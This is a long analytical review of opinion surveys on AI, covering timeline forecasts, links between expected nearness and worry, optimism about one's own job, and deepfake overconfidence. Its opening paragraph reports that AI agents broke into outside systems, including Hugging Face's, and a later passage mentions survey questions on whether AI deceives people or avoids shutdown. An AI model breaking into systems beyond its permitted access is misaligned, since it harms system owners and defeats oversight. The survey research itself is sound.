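The September polls followed disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single poll can't show whether the break-ins frightened people, because it records only how people felt at the time, and there was a lot of other news. Landymore mentions an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Public First began its interviews the day after that essay appeared. Pollsters also tend to ask about a subject when it is in the news, so their figures may overrepresent moments of alarm.

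A better test compares answers to the same question before and after the disclosures. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, little changed from March. The disclosures don't seem to have changed people's general view of AI much, although a question about daily life might not capture a change in fear about human survival. YouGov's repeated question does cover survival, but concern was already rising in 2025, before the break-ins, and conservatives were no more concerned in 2026 than in 2023.

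Even a sudden jump in concern would not show that feeling nearer to the danger had caused it, because other things would have changed too, as with the Australian bushfires. A break-in is also evidence that AI systems can do things their developers did not intend, so becoming more worried may be sensible. If a major story broke while researchers were interviewing, they could narrow the possibilities by comparing people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. They would also need to ask how near the danger felt.

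In June, Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a salient issue. The July break-ins had not done so by Gallup's September poll. The share of respondents naming technology as the country's most important problem had gone from under 0.5% to 1%, but that difference could easily be chance in a sample of about 1,000 people, and the share had also been 1% in April.

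## Surveys of when people expect advanced AI, and whether that goes with worry

A person can think AI will probably cause a catastrophe but expect it long after their own death. To learn how distant the danger seems in time, researchers have to ask people when they expect it. They have asked several times since 2018, and the typical answer has ranged from two years away to never.

### The dates people give

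GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers in the same way as an earlier survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, and the researchers' gave a 50% chance by 2061.

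Five years later, Americans gave even shorter estimates. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Between May and July 2023, they asked 1,099 adults to guess how many years away several kinds of AI were. Among people who didn't answer "never", the median guess was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

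Swedes were much more doubtful. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey from the summer and autumn of 2024, answered by 1,026 of a random sample of 4,046 adults. Only 28% thought that AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans (AGI), and about 13% expected this within ten years. According to the abstract, people projected AGI more than 20 years ahead, but only 5% chose that answer, and most of those who expected AGI at all gave an earlier date.

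More Swedes (34%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do "all types of jobs", although a superintelligence should be harder to build than a system that matches people. This may be because "all types of jobs" includes nursing and plumbing, and someone can imagine a dangerous machine that can't do those jobs.

In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that very few of 2,000 American adults thought expert-level or superhuman AI would never arrive, though respondents expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, published the survey.

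*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent dates, from an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly. Superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. AI experts expected this by 2030 and members of the public by 2037. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

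| Survey | What people dated | How they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, US, 2018 | Machines better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | A probability for each of three years | Median 54% by 2028 |
| Anthis and colleagues, US, 2023 | "AGI", with no definition | A number of years, "already" or "never" | Median two years, leaving out "never" |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | AI that does all types of jobs as well as humans | "Will" or "will not", then a range of years | 72% never |
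| Forecasting Research Institute, public panel, 2026 | AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | The year with a 50% chance | Median 2037 |

### Why the dates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from what people thought they were predicting. The Sentience Institute says it deliberately left AGI undefined in the AIMS survey to learn what the term meant to people. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, so many of them probably thought AGI meant something less capable.

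In March 2023, Dupont, Wride and colleagues asked 2,052 American adults what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human (*What does the public think about AI?*, 2023). The most popular answer, at 47%, was to hold a conversation, which ChatGPT could already do. In the report's summary, 28% thought AGI already existed and the average expected arrival was between 2023 and 2029, but the main text gives 21% and a median in the 2030s. In a follow-up by Public First, the polling firm behind the report, 55% expected human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before. The 56% figure fits a median in the 2030s better, because a median before 2030 would leave almost nobody choosing the 2030s.

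Wording affects experts' forecasts too. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of this 69-year gap must come from the wording. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier date has been reported far more widely. The Swedish question resembles the one about occupations, which may explain some of the Swedes' scepticism.

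Zhang and Dafoe doubted that differing definitions explained why the public expected advanced AI so much earlier than researchers did. In a 2017 pilot, they had asked a different group of Americans about AI with the intelligence of an average human. That group gave a median 44% chance of it by 2027, close to the 54% by 2028 in the main survey. But both groups gave a probability for each of several years. This format may bring dates forward, because someone with no idea can write 50% for a near year and then has to give higher numbers for later ones.

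The format also changes how many people say "never". In the main AIMS survey of 2023, 10% chose "never" when asked to guess how many years until AI becomes sentient. When the same sample was asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 24% said it could not and 38% were unsure. Many people who were unsure seem to have given a date when asked for a number. Fors Connolly and colleagues instead made people choose between "will" and "will not" before mentioning dates, with no option for people who didn't know.

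How researchers treat people who answer "never" can affect the result more than anything else. Among Swedes asked when AI would do every job, the median answer is "never" if the "nevers" count as infinitely late dates, but 11 to 15 years away if they are left out, as they are in the AIMS figures. The headlines "the public expects AGI in two years" and "most people don't expect AGI" could therefore both come from one survey.

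### Straight lines and doubling

People could also see advanced AI as distant because they underestimate how fast it is improving. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate the growth of something that keeps doubling, typically by expecting it to grow by the same amount each period.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI system can manage tasks that take a person one hour, and that the length of task it can manage doubles every four months.

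| Time from now | Doubling every four months | Straight line from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |

After four months, the doubling curve and the straight line are still indistinguishable. But the doubling curve puts a system that can do a task requiring a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, less than two and a half years away, while the straight line puts it 53 years away. A 40-year-old who extrapolated the straight line would conclude that such a system would arrive in their grandchildren's time. They would see it as distant because of a mistake in arithmetic, which a vivid description of the danger would not correct.

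The 2026 panel gives some evidence of such underestimation. Respondents forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026. The research organisation METR measures this length by how long a skilled person would need. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

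However, the public's longer-term forecast is later than even linear growth would imply. An increase from 1.5 to 3 hours between April and December, continued at the same pace, would reach eight hours in the spring of 2029, but the public's median forecast was 2037. The two medians may come from different people, but most respondents must have expected progress to slow sharply, or answered each question without considering the other. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is about what linear growth from their own first forecast would give.

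People can also underestimate AI progress without this bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks testing mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Scores on these benchmarks can't exceed 100%, so they can't keep doubling. Exponential growth can also slow, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown may have good reasons.

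The bias doesn't explain the early surveys well, because it should make people's predicted dates too late. In 2018 and 2023, Americans gave earlier dates for human-level AI than experts did. These Americans probably weren't extrapolating a curve. People asked about "AGI" may answer from the impression that AI is moving fast, whereas people asked about eight-hour software tasks may start from today's figure and work forwards.

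### Whether people who expect it sooner worry more

People who expect advanced AI sooner probably do worry about it more, at least among those who work on AI, but the link seems modest. The clearest evidence is from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Of those who agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be an important concern for the field, 74% thought that recent research had brought it significantly closer, compared with 37% of those who disagreed. That is a correlation of roughly 0.37. However, the researchers were judging progress rather than giving dates, and "an important concern" could mean an exciting subject as easily as a dangerous one.

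Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. But 77% of the experts also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that AI could cause before AGI exists. Only one in ten of the people Field invited responded, and most of the few safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which limits what can be concluded from the averages.

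The evidence for the general public is less direct. Bryson Gillette scored people on how well they knew what AI can already do. In the top group, 86% expected somebody to develop expert-level AI and 79% thought that potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 59% and 48% in the bottom group. The group more likely to expect advanced AI also took extinction more seriously, but this does not show that the same individuals held both views.

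The poll by Dupont and colleagues suggests that distance isn't the main reason for a lack of worry. About half of those who gave an opinion put the chance of AI causing extinction within a hundred years below 1%. Asked why, only 9% of this group said that advanced AI would not be developed in that time, while more than half thought that something else was likelier to destroy civilisation first. Some of them may still have expected advanced AI only near the end of the century.

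Comparisons of the public with experts also suggest that expected dates are not the main influence on pessimism about AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the public expected high-level machine intelligence decades earlier than researchers did and was more pessimistic about it, averaging −0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.08 for the researchers. In the 2026 panel, the public expected slower progress than the experts did but was again more pessimistic. Only 42% of the public thought that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The two surveys asked different questions, but if dates mattered most, the public should have been less pessimistic than the experts in the 2026 panel.

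The Swedish survey has no worry scale, but it shows who expects harm. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, which sorts people by their patterns of answers, and found three groups.

| Group | Share of respondents | Expect medical breakthroughs | Expect mass unemployment | Expect better living standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 47% | 96% | 21% | 60% |
| Ambivalents | 42% | 81% | 70% | 30% |
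| Sceptics | 11% | 33% | 8% | 0% |

Among the ambivalents, 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 11% of the optimists. Nearly everyone in both groups expected AI to transform medicine, so the groups differ in whether they think a powerful technology will also do harm. The analysis did not consider when people expected each development, only whether they did.

A better estimate would need each person's expected date and level of worry, and AIMS has both. The 2023 survey that asked for dates also asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned. Anthis and colleagues have made the data available, so other researchers can calculate the correlation and control for age, education, politics and knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may eventually allow a similar analysis. *Forecasting Major Risks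 from AI* reports that the panel's next wave asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

Anyone correlating expected dates with worry has to decide how to treat the answers "already" and "never". Someone who thinks AGI exists because ChatGPT can hold a conversation has the earliest possible date but has seen no catastrophe, so may be among the least worried. Someone who answers "never" has no date to enter. If researchers drop these answers, they lose the people who see AGI as most distant, and may find a weak link between dates and worry for that reason alone.

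### Three explanations for a link

If people who expect advanced AI sooner worry more about it, the simplest explanation is that nearness causes worry, either because nearer events stir more feeling or because less time remains to make AI safe. Surveys can't distinguish these two reasons or show that the expectation came before the worry, so some researchers have run experiments that assign people a date for the arrival of advanced AI.

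Worry could instead make the date seem nearer. A person frightened by a news story about AI may feel that disaster is close and give an early year. The Swedish data allow a partial test, because fear should bring forward the dates of harms more than those of benefits. But people who expected mass unemployment early also tended to expect higher living standards early, and this correlation (0.59) was as strong as the one between the dates for unemployment and for a deterioration of democracy. The dates for uncontrollable superintelligence correlated most strongly with those for AI that can do every job (0.70), but also with those for medical breakthroughs (0.42).

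People therefore seem to have a general sense of how fast AI is moving, which they apply to good and bad outcomes alike. Some may also tend to choose early dates whatever the question. Fear could still affect their answers, and it could make bad outcomes seem further away, as with the residents of flood-prone areas who distanced themselves from consequences that overwhelmed them.

The last explanation is that interest in AI affects both forecasts and worry. Someone who reads about AI every day will see both short forecasts and warnings about extinction, and may come to believe both. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites research suggesting that optimistic portrayals in news and entertainment inflate people's expectations of AI, so media coverage could lead people to expect advanced AI sooner without making them more worried.

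The Bryson Gillette survey shows how hard it is to measure interest or knowledge fairly. Its knowledge questions included whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. People who already find AI sinister would tend to say yes, and so score higher, even if they didn't know the answers. Some of the link between knowledge and fear of extinction may therefore come from how the survey measured knowledge. By contrast, 46 per cent of people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, and this group was more likely than other people to think that expert-level AI would be prevented.

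The Swedish results are also evidence against a simple effect of interest. People who rated their knowledge of AI highly had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but were about as likely as others to be ambivalent rather than optimistic. They also gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence (a correlation of 0.14). Self-rated knowledge was therefore associated with expecting AI to matter, but had little to do with expecting it to do harm.

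These explanations can all be partly true. Repeated surveys of the same people could help distinguish between the explanations if they also tracked how much each person reads about AI.

### Whether people act on short dates

Someone who expected AGI in two years might save more or less money, change career, put off a long training course or give time to a campaign. The Sentience Institute similarly argues that if people expect AGI or superintelligence within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI laws. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 63% supported banning AGI that is smarter than humans. But respondents could support a policy without having to act on it, and these totals don't show that people who expected AGI sooner were more supportive than others.

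Many people seem to hold their predicted dates only loosely. In the poll by Dupont and colleagues, 45% of workers thought an AI could do their job better than them within a decade, and the share rose only moderately when the question covered the distant future. Most workers seem to have decided whether AI could do their job at all, and paid little attention to the deadline. Only 29% thought their job would disappear if an AI could do it better, so even those who took the date seriously had less reason to retrain. Fors Connolly and colleagues also say it is unclear how informed their respondents' guesses were.

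People who expect AGI soon also won't change their plans if they think it will have little effect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The public's average rating was 7.25, a little above the level of credit cards. It had risen by 0.07 in nine months, compared with 0.39 among superforecasters.

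A person can do nothing and still be sincere, though. Anthis and colleagues point out that people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it online, and that many vote for compulsory recycling without having recycled voluntarily. People may want the government to solve a problem they can't solve alone, which is a reasonable view of AGI. This could also help explain why voters who told Jain's pollsters that extinction was likely were hardly more inclined than others to make AI a voting priority.

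An AIMS respondent who said in mid-2023 that AGI was two years away was predicting it for mid-2025, which has now passed. Anthis and colleagues recruit new people for each wave, so they can't ask whether that respondent changed any plans, decided that AGI had arrived, or moved the date.

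## Studies of people who expect AI to harm others more than themselves

Someone who expects AI to do serious harm within a few years may still expect it to fall on other people. This is social distance, and since 1980 psychologists have studied something close to it called unrealistic optimism, the belief that one's own risk is lower than that of comparable people, or lower than it really is. Many American workers now predict that AI will destroy jobs but expect to keep their own. That looks like unrealistic optimism, although most of these workers could turn out to be right.

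### How psychologists measure unrealistic optimism

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On the whole, the students rated their own chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones.

Later studies typically ask people how likely they are to experience something, such as heart disease, compared with the average student of their age and sex, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). A marathon runner with healthy parents may have good reason to answer −3, but a group as a whole can't be below its own average, so the answers should average zero. For bad events the average is usually negative, and researchers have interpreted this as optimism. The method is convenient because researchers don't need to know anyone's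 true risk.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique that reuses Weinstein's title, showed that people with no bias at all can produce the same result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain this by imagining people who know their own future. Suppose that 5 people in a group of 100 will get a disease, and that everyone knows who they are. The other 95 have no risk, compared with an average of 5%, so they answer −1. The 5 who will fall ill answer +3, the highest number available. The average is

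(95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8

Nobody is wrong, but a researcher would conclude that the group was optimistic, because the answers would cancel out only if each of the 5 answered +19. In line with this, an earlier experiment found more apparent optimism on a scale from −4 to +4, which doesn't allow that answer, than on one from −100 to +100.

A wider scale does not remove the problem, because a random sample is more likely to include too few victims of a rare event than too many. If 6% of a population will get a disease, a random sample of 100 people will contain fewer than 6 of them about 44% of the time and more than 6 about 39% of the time.

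People can also seem optimistic because they misjudge how common an event is. Suppose that 5% of workers will lose their jobs to AI, but everyone believes that 20% will. Each worker has a clue about their own job, such as how their employer talks about automation, and the clue is right four times out of five. The clue points to job loss for 23% of workers, who should put their own risk at 50%, and to job security for the other 77%, who should put it at about 6%. On average, workers estimate their own risk at 16% and the average worker's at 20%. They seem optimistic, even though they have reasoned correctly from what they believe and, on average, have overestimated their own risk more than threefold.

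If statistical effects like these explain the usual results, apparent optimism should depend on how rare an event is rather than how bad it is. Harris and colleagues tested this in five studies. In the first, people rated themselves less likely than average to experience rare good events, which looks like pessimism. They also rated themselves more likely than average to experience four of the five bad events they considered common. After the researchers accounted for how common the events were, desirability made no difference to the ratings.

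In the other four studies, people estimated how likely a bad outcome was, and the researchers varied whether it would affect them or someone else. In two of these studies, the outcome was a real loss of £5. People did not think it less likely when it would happen to them. In two of the four studies, they judged a bad outcome more likely than a neutral one, which is the opposite of optimism.

Losing £5 is very different from having a heart attack, and Harris and colleagues accept that people in ordinary life also have to look for information and may do so in a biased way. Their results also fit another explanation, egocentrism. People may think about how unlikely a rare event is for them and forget that it is just as unlikely for everyone else. They would make this mistake even if they had no wish to believe they were safe.

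Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, with Weinstein among the authors, had already replied to Harris and Hahn by separating four kinds of unrealistic optimism. Applied to job loss, they look like this:

| | One person | A group |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with what happens | A worker puts their risk at 5% when it is really 30% | Workers put their risk at 5% on average, and 15% of them lose their jobs |
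| Compared with other people | A call-centre worker thinks they are safer than colleagues who do the same work equally well | Workers on average think they are safer than the average worker |

Shepperd and colleagues argue that the statistical criticism applies mainly to groups that compare themselves with others, and that even there it is less damaging than it seems. Harris and colleagues accept the distinction but reply that the vast majority of the research measured such comparisons. They think the evidence for other kinds of unrealistic optimism is also overstated, but they do not make that argument there. For AI, the safest evidence of unrealistic optimism would therefore come from comparing people's estimates of their own risk with what later happened to them.

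### Workers who expect job losses but not their own

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of American adults in March 2026 thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, only 30% of workers in the same poll feared that AI could make their own job obsolete, up from 21%.

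Other surveys show the same pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years. In a separate Gallup survey, 18% of employees thought they were very or somewhat likely to lose their own job to AI or automation within five years. In the CBS News poll of September 2026, workers tended to expect fewer jobs overall, but more of them expected AI to make their own job easier than to make it harder. These beliefs are compatible, since an employer may need fewer people once the work is easier.

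Most of these surveys compare a question about the country with one about the respondent. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* allows a closer comparison because it covers workers' views of both their own jobs and their industry. In December 2025, 10% were worried about losing their job to AI, while 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%.

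Workers can report a gap this large without deceiving themselves. One question is about whether any layoffs will happen in the industry, and the other is about whether the respondent will be laid off. If AI eliminates one job in ten in an industry, every worker there can correctly predict layoffs, even though nine in ten will keep their jobs. Each worker may also estimate their own risk at 10% and reasonably not feel very worried, so almost nobody would report being worried about a layoff that happens to a tenth of them.

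Gallup also asked about different periods, five years for people's own jobs and ten for the country's. Employers can reduce the number of jobs by hiring fewer people, which mostly harms people who are looking for work. This may be one reason why young adults have become gloomier. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

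Workers also seem to use real information about their own jobs. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that workers are more likely to fear losing their jobs if generative AI can do a larger share of the tasks in their occupation. The Boston Fed researchers found the most fear in consumer services (23%), leisure services (21%) and firm services (15%), and the least in education (2%). A teacher who feels safer than a call-centre worker may be right. But in Harris and Hahn's examples, such information also produces apparent optimism, because people who know they are safer than average will say so.

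Low fear also fit what had happened by early 2026. When Gallup asked people who had been laid off and were still unemployed to give the main reason in their own words, 1% cited AI or automation. Some of the others may have lost work to AI without knowing it, because an employer can describe such a layoff as cutting costs.

Question wording can almost eliminate the gap between the harm people expect AI to do to others and the harm they expect it to do to themselves. The State of AI's *The Fear Gap* (2026) describes a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% believed AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. That is about three times the share of employees who told Gallup that their own job was likely to go. "Could" is much weaker than "likely", and a household may contain several workers.

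A better test will be possible in 2028, five years after Gallup first asked employees how likely they were to lose their job to technology within five years. Gallup's panel includes many of the same people in each wave. In most waves, only 3% to 4% said they were very likely to lose their job this way. If a much larger share has done so by 2028, the group was probably too optimistic. Even then, the test would be fairer if Gallup had asked each worker for a percentage, because some people may have meant a one-in-three chance by "somewhat likely" and others a two-in-three chance.

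### Personal and social harm in the same question

Comparisons are more informative when both questions have the same wording and cover the same period. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative for society, and for them personally (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Negative effects on society were expected by 40% and negative effects on themselves by 31%, while 16% expected a positive impact on society and 23% expected one on themselves.

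The nine-point gap is far smaller than the gaps for jobs, which suggests that much of those came from differences between the questions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) gives the answers by age:

| Age | Negative for society | Negative for them | Not sure about society | Not sure about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 37% | 8% | 12% |
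| 30–49 | 39% | 30% | 12% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 28% | 12% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 28% | 21% | 29% |
| All adults | 40% | 31% | 13% | 19% |

People were less sure how AI would affect them than how it would affect society, but this explains little of the gap. Among those who gave a definite opinion, 46% expected a negative impact on society and 38% expected one on themselves. The gap was similar at every age. Young adults were the most pessimistic about both themselves and society, so they do not seem to think that being young or good with technology will protect them.

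Respondents could be right about some of the remaining gap. AI might damage elections or public trust without making most people's own lives noticeably worse, or it might do great harm to a minority. Pew's question doesn't distinguish these possibilities from wishful thinking.

People do expect some harms from AI to affect them personally. In the same survey, 71% thought that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make it more secure. Perhaps this is because most people have little reason to think that a company protects their data better than other people's data, whereas a nurse can give reasons why AI won't take her job.

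### Whether the gap is shrinking

Only a few surveys have asked more than once about AI's harm both to respondents themselves and to others. In 2025, 15% of workers surveyed by Gallup thought they were likely to lose their own job (Fortune, 2026).

| Survey | Expect fewer jobs overall | Fear for own job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | 56% | 21% | 35 points |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
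| Gallup, 2025 | 73% | 15% | 58 points |
| Gallup, 2026 | 79% | 18% | 61 points |

The gap has grown slightly in percentage points, but fear for one's own job has risen faster in proportion. In the Boston Fed surveys, that fear doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. Both comparisons can mislead, because a figure already above 70% has little room to rise and a figure below 20% can easily grow by a large proportion.

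Odds, the share of people who hold a belief divided by the share who don't, avoid most of this problem. In Quinnipiac's polls, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.8 for jobs overall and 1.6 for people's own jobs. In Gallup's surveys, the factors were about 1.4 and 1.2. The two beliefs have therefore risen roughly together, and there is no good evidence yet that the gap is closing. These changes cover only about a year, and a few points of sampling error could alter the comparison.

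### What news changes

In three studies published in 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook tested the impersonal impact hypothesis, the idea that people can learn from the news that a danger is growing without concluding that they are in more danger themselves. They concluded that media reports mainly change people's judgements of how common or serious a problem is in society, and have much less influence on judgements of their own risk. One plausible reason is that readers learn little about their own street from a report of burglaries across a city.

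If this applies to AI, a year of news about layoffs and dangerous systems should have made people more pessimistic about the country without changing how they saw their own lives. The strict version of this prediction is wrong, since fear for one's own job rose too. Pessimism about daily life also rose. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. The share expecting fewer jobs rose 14 points over the same period.

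But the news may not have caused the change in personal beliefs. Many people's employers began using AI during that year, and some will have seen it take over tasks they or their colleagues used to do. According to Fortune, 23% of employees in organisations that have adopted AI thought their job was likely to disappear, compared with 18% of all employees. A change caused by experience at work would be consistent with Tyler and Cook's account, which is only that people don't learn much about their own risk from the media.

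A more direct test would randomly assign people to read a report about AI layoffs or one on another subject, then ask how much risk they see to the country's jobs and to their own. Tyler and Cook's account predicts a clear difference between the groups on the first question and little or none on the second. The same experiment with a report about human extinction would be harder to interpret, because readers might come to think humanity is in more danger without feeling less safe, even though extinction would kill them too.

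### Deepfakes and persuasion

People may also think that AI will deceive others more than themselves. Media researchers use the term "third-person perception" for the belief that mass media influence other people more than oneself. Someone with this belief might worry a great deal about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) while assuming they would recognise one.

People's own experience is an especially poor guide to how easily AI can mislead them because, unlike workers who lose their jobs, people who believe a fake video usually don't find out. They remember the fakes they spotted, so almost everyone's experience suggests that they are good at spotting them. People also usually don't notice when a chatbot slowly changes their opinions, because the new opinions feel like their own.

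Comparing people's ratings of themselves and others is not enough to show a bias. If a deepfake fools one viewer in ten, the other nine are right to think they were harder to fool than average. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing people a mixture of real and fake clips, asking them to predict their own score and the average score, and comparing these predictions with the actual scores. If their predictions for themselves average 80% but their scores average 60%, they are overconfident as a group, whatever they think of others.

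About half of adults use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 28% of all adults said chatbots helped how informed they were and 5% said chatbots hurt it, so only about one user in ten reported harm. For creativity, 21% reported help and 11% reported harm. Yet most people in the October ABC poll saw a high risk of people losing the ability to decide things without AI. The questions are too different to measure a gap between the two, and that risk may lie in the future. But users who had started to lose that ability might not notice.

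Young adults are again less likely to think that AI harms other people more than it harms them. McClain and Park note that adults under 30 are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as to say chatbots help it.

### When the harm would strike everyone

Asking people to compare their own risk with the average person's makes little sense for extinction. If AI kills everyone, everyone's risk is the same, so the only correct answer on a scale from −3 to +3 is zero. Harris and colleagues point out that people should also answer zero whenever they have no information that distinguishes them from the average person. Someone who answers −2, meaning their risk is below average, has either misunderstood the question or is picturing a smaller catastrophe, in which living far from a city or having stored food might help.

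An 85-year-old is much less likely than a 25-year-old to be alive in 2060, so older people can correctly say that they are less likely than average to die in an AI catastrophe. A survey with many older respondents could look optimistic for this reason alone, even if those respondents are very worried about their grandchildren.

That leaves each person's estimate of their own risk, and whether they imagine they could cope. Researchers can't check the estimate against the true risk, which is unknown and which experts disagree about enormously, but they can check whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other. Suppose a 30-year-old puts the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2060 at 15%, and thinks they otherwise have a 90% chance of living until then. By these estimates, their chance of dying in that extinction is at least 13.5%. If they put it at 2%, their estimates are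 inconsistent, because they are treating themselves as likely to survive an event that would kill everyone.

Such an answer would be better evidence that people feel invulnerable than any of the gaps in the job surveys, as long as the researchers could rule out careless responses. In their autumn 2026 polls on survival and extinction, Quinnipiac, Public First and ABC's pollsters asked about humanity, so their published results can't show whether people include themselves.

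Coping is easier to study with ordinary harms, such as job loss. The Boston Fed researchers asked workers whether they could adapt to AI, either by themselves or with training. They grouped workers who feared losing their job or earning less with those who were considering other work and did not think they could adapt. This group made up 18% of workers in 2025, up from about 11% in 2024. Since 60% expected trouble in their industry, many workers apparently thought that it would not affect them or that they could cope.

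Workers' confidence may also come from how their employers treat them. Makridis found that employees who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected at work, were about six to seven points less likely to fear losing their job, after he accounted for other workplace factors. Good treatment doesn't change what AI can do, but these workers may be right to feel safer if considerate employers are slower to replace their staff.

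Pollsters could ask people who say they worry about AI ending humanity how well they would cope if it happened. The question sounds absurd, but a respondent who said they would probably manage must have been thinking of something much less severe than extinction.

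## Studies of whether using AI tools makes advanced AI seem nearer

Starting to use AI tools may change the views of people who have thought of AI as mainly affecting others, but the direction of the change is hard to predict.

An accountant who has always regarded powerful AI as science fiction might give an AI tool a set of accounts that would take her a day to reconcile, and see it finish in ten minutes. She could then picture a machine doing her job, and might start to expect AGI within a few years. Using the tool would have made powerful AI seem more concrete, and so nearer and more worrying.

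The same accountant might instead use the tool for a year without incident and, as Weber's account of learning from experience predicts, come to think of it much like a spreadsheet. Or she might catch the tool inventing a receipt and decide that AGI is decades away. Either experience would make her worry less about catastrophe, but the first would make AI feel close and harmless, while the second would make powerful AI feel further off. A researcher who asked only about worry couldn't distinguish the two.

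No published study appears to have measured how near AGI seems to people before and after they start using AI tools. Most of the research measures how people feel about AI in general, so it provides more evidence about worry than about nearness.

### What users and non-users think

In 2025, according to Gallup's *AI*, Americans split evenly between calling AI just the latest in a long line of technological advances and calling it something very different that threatens to harm people and society. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% called it just another advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it. This fits the prediction that using AI makes it seem ordinary, and Gallup suggested that acceptance may grow as more people use it.

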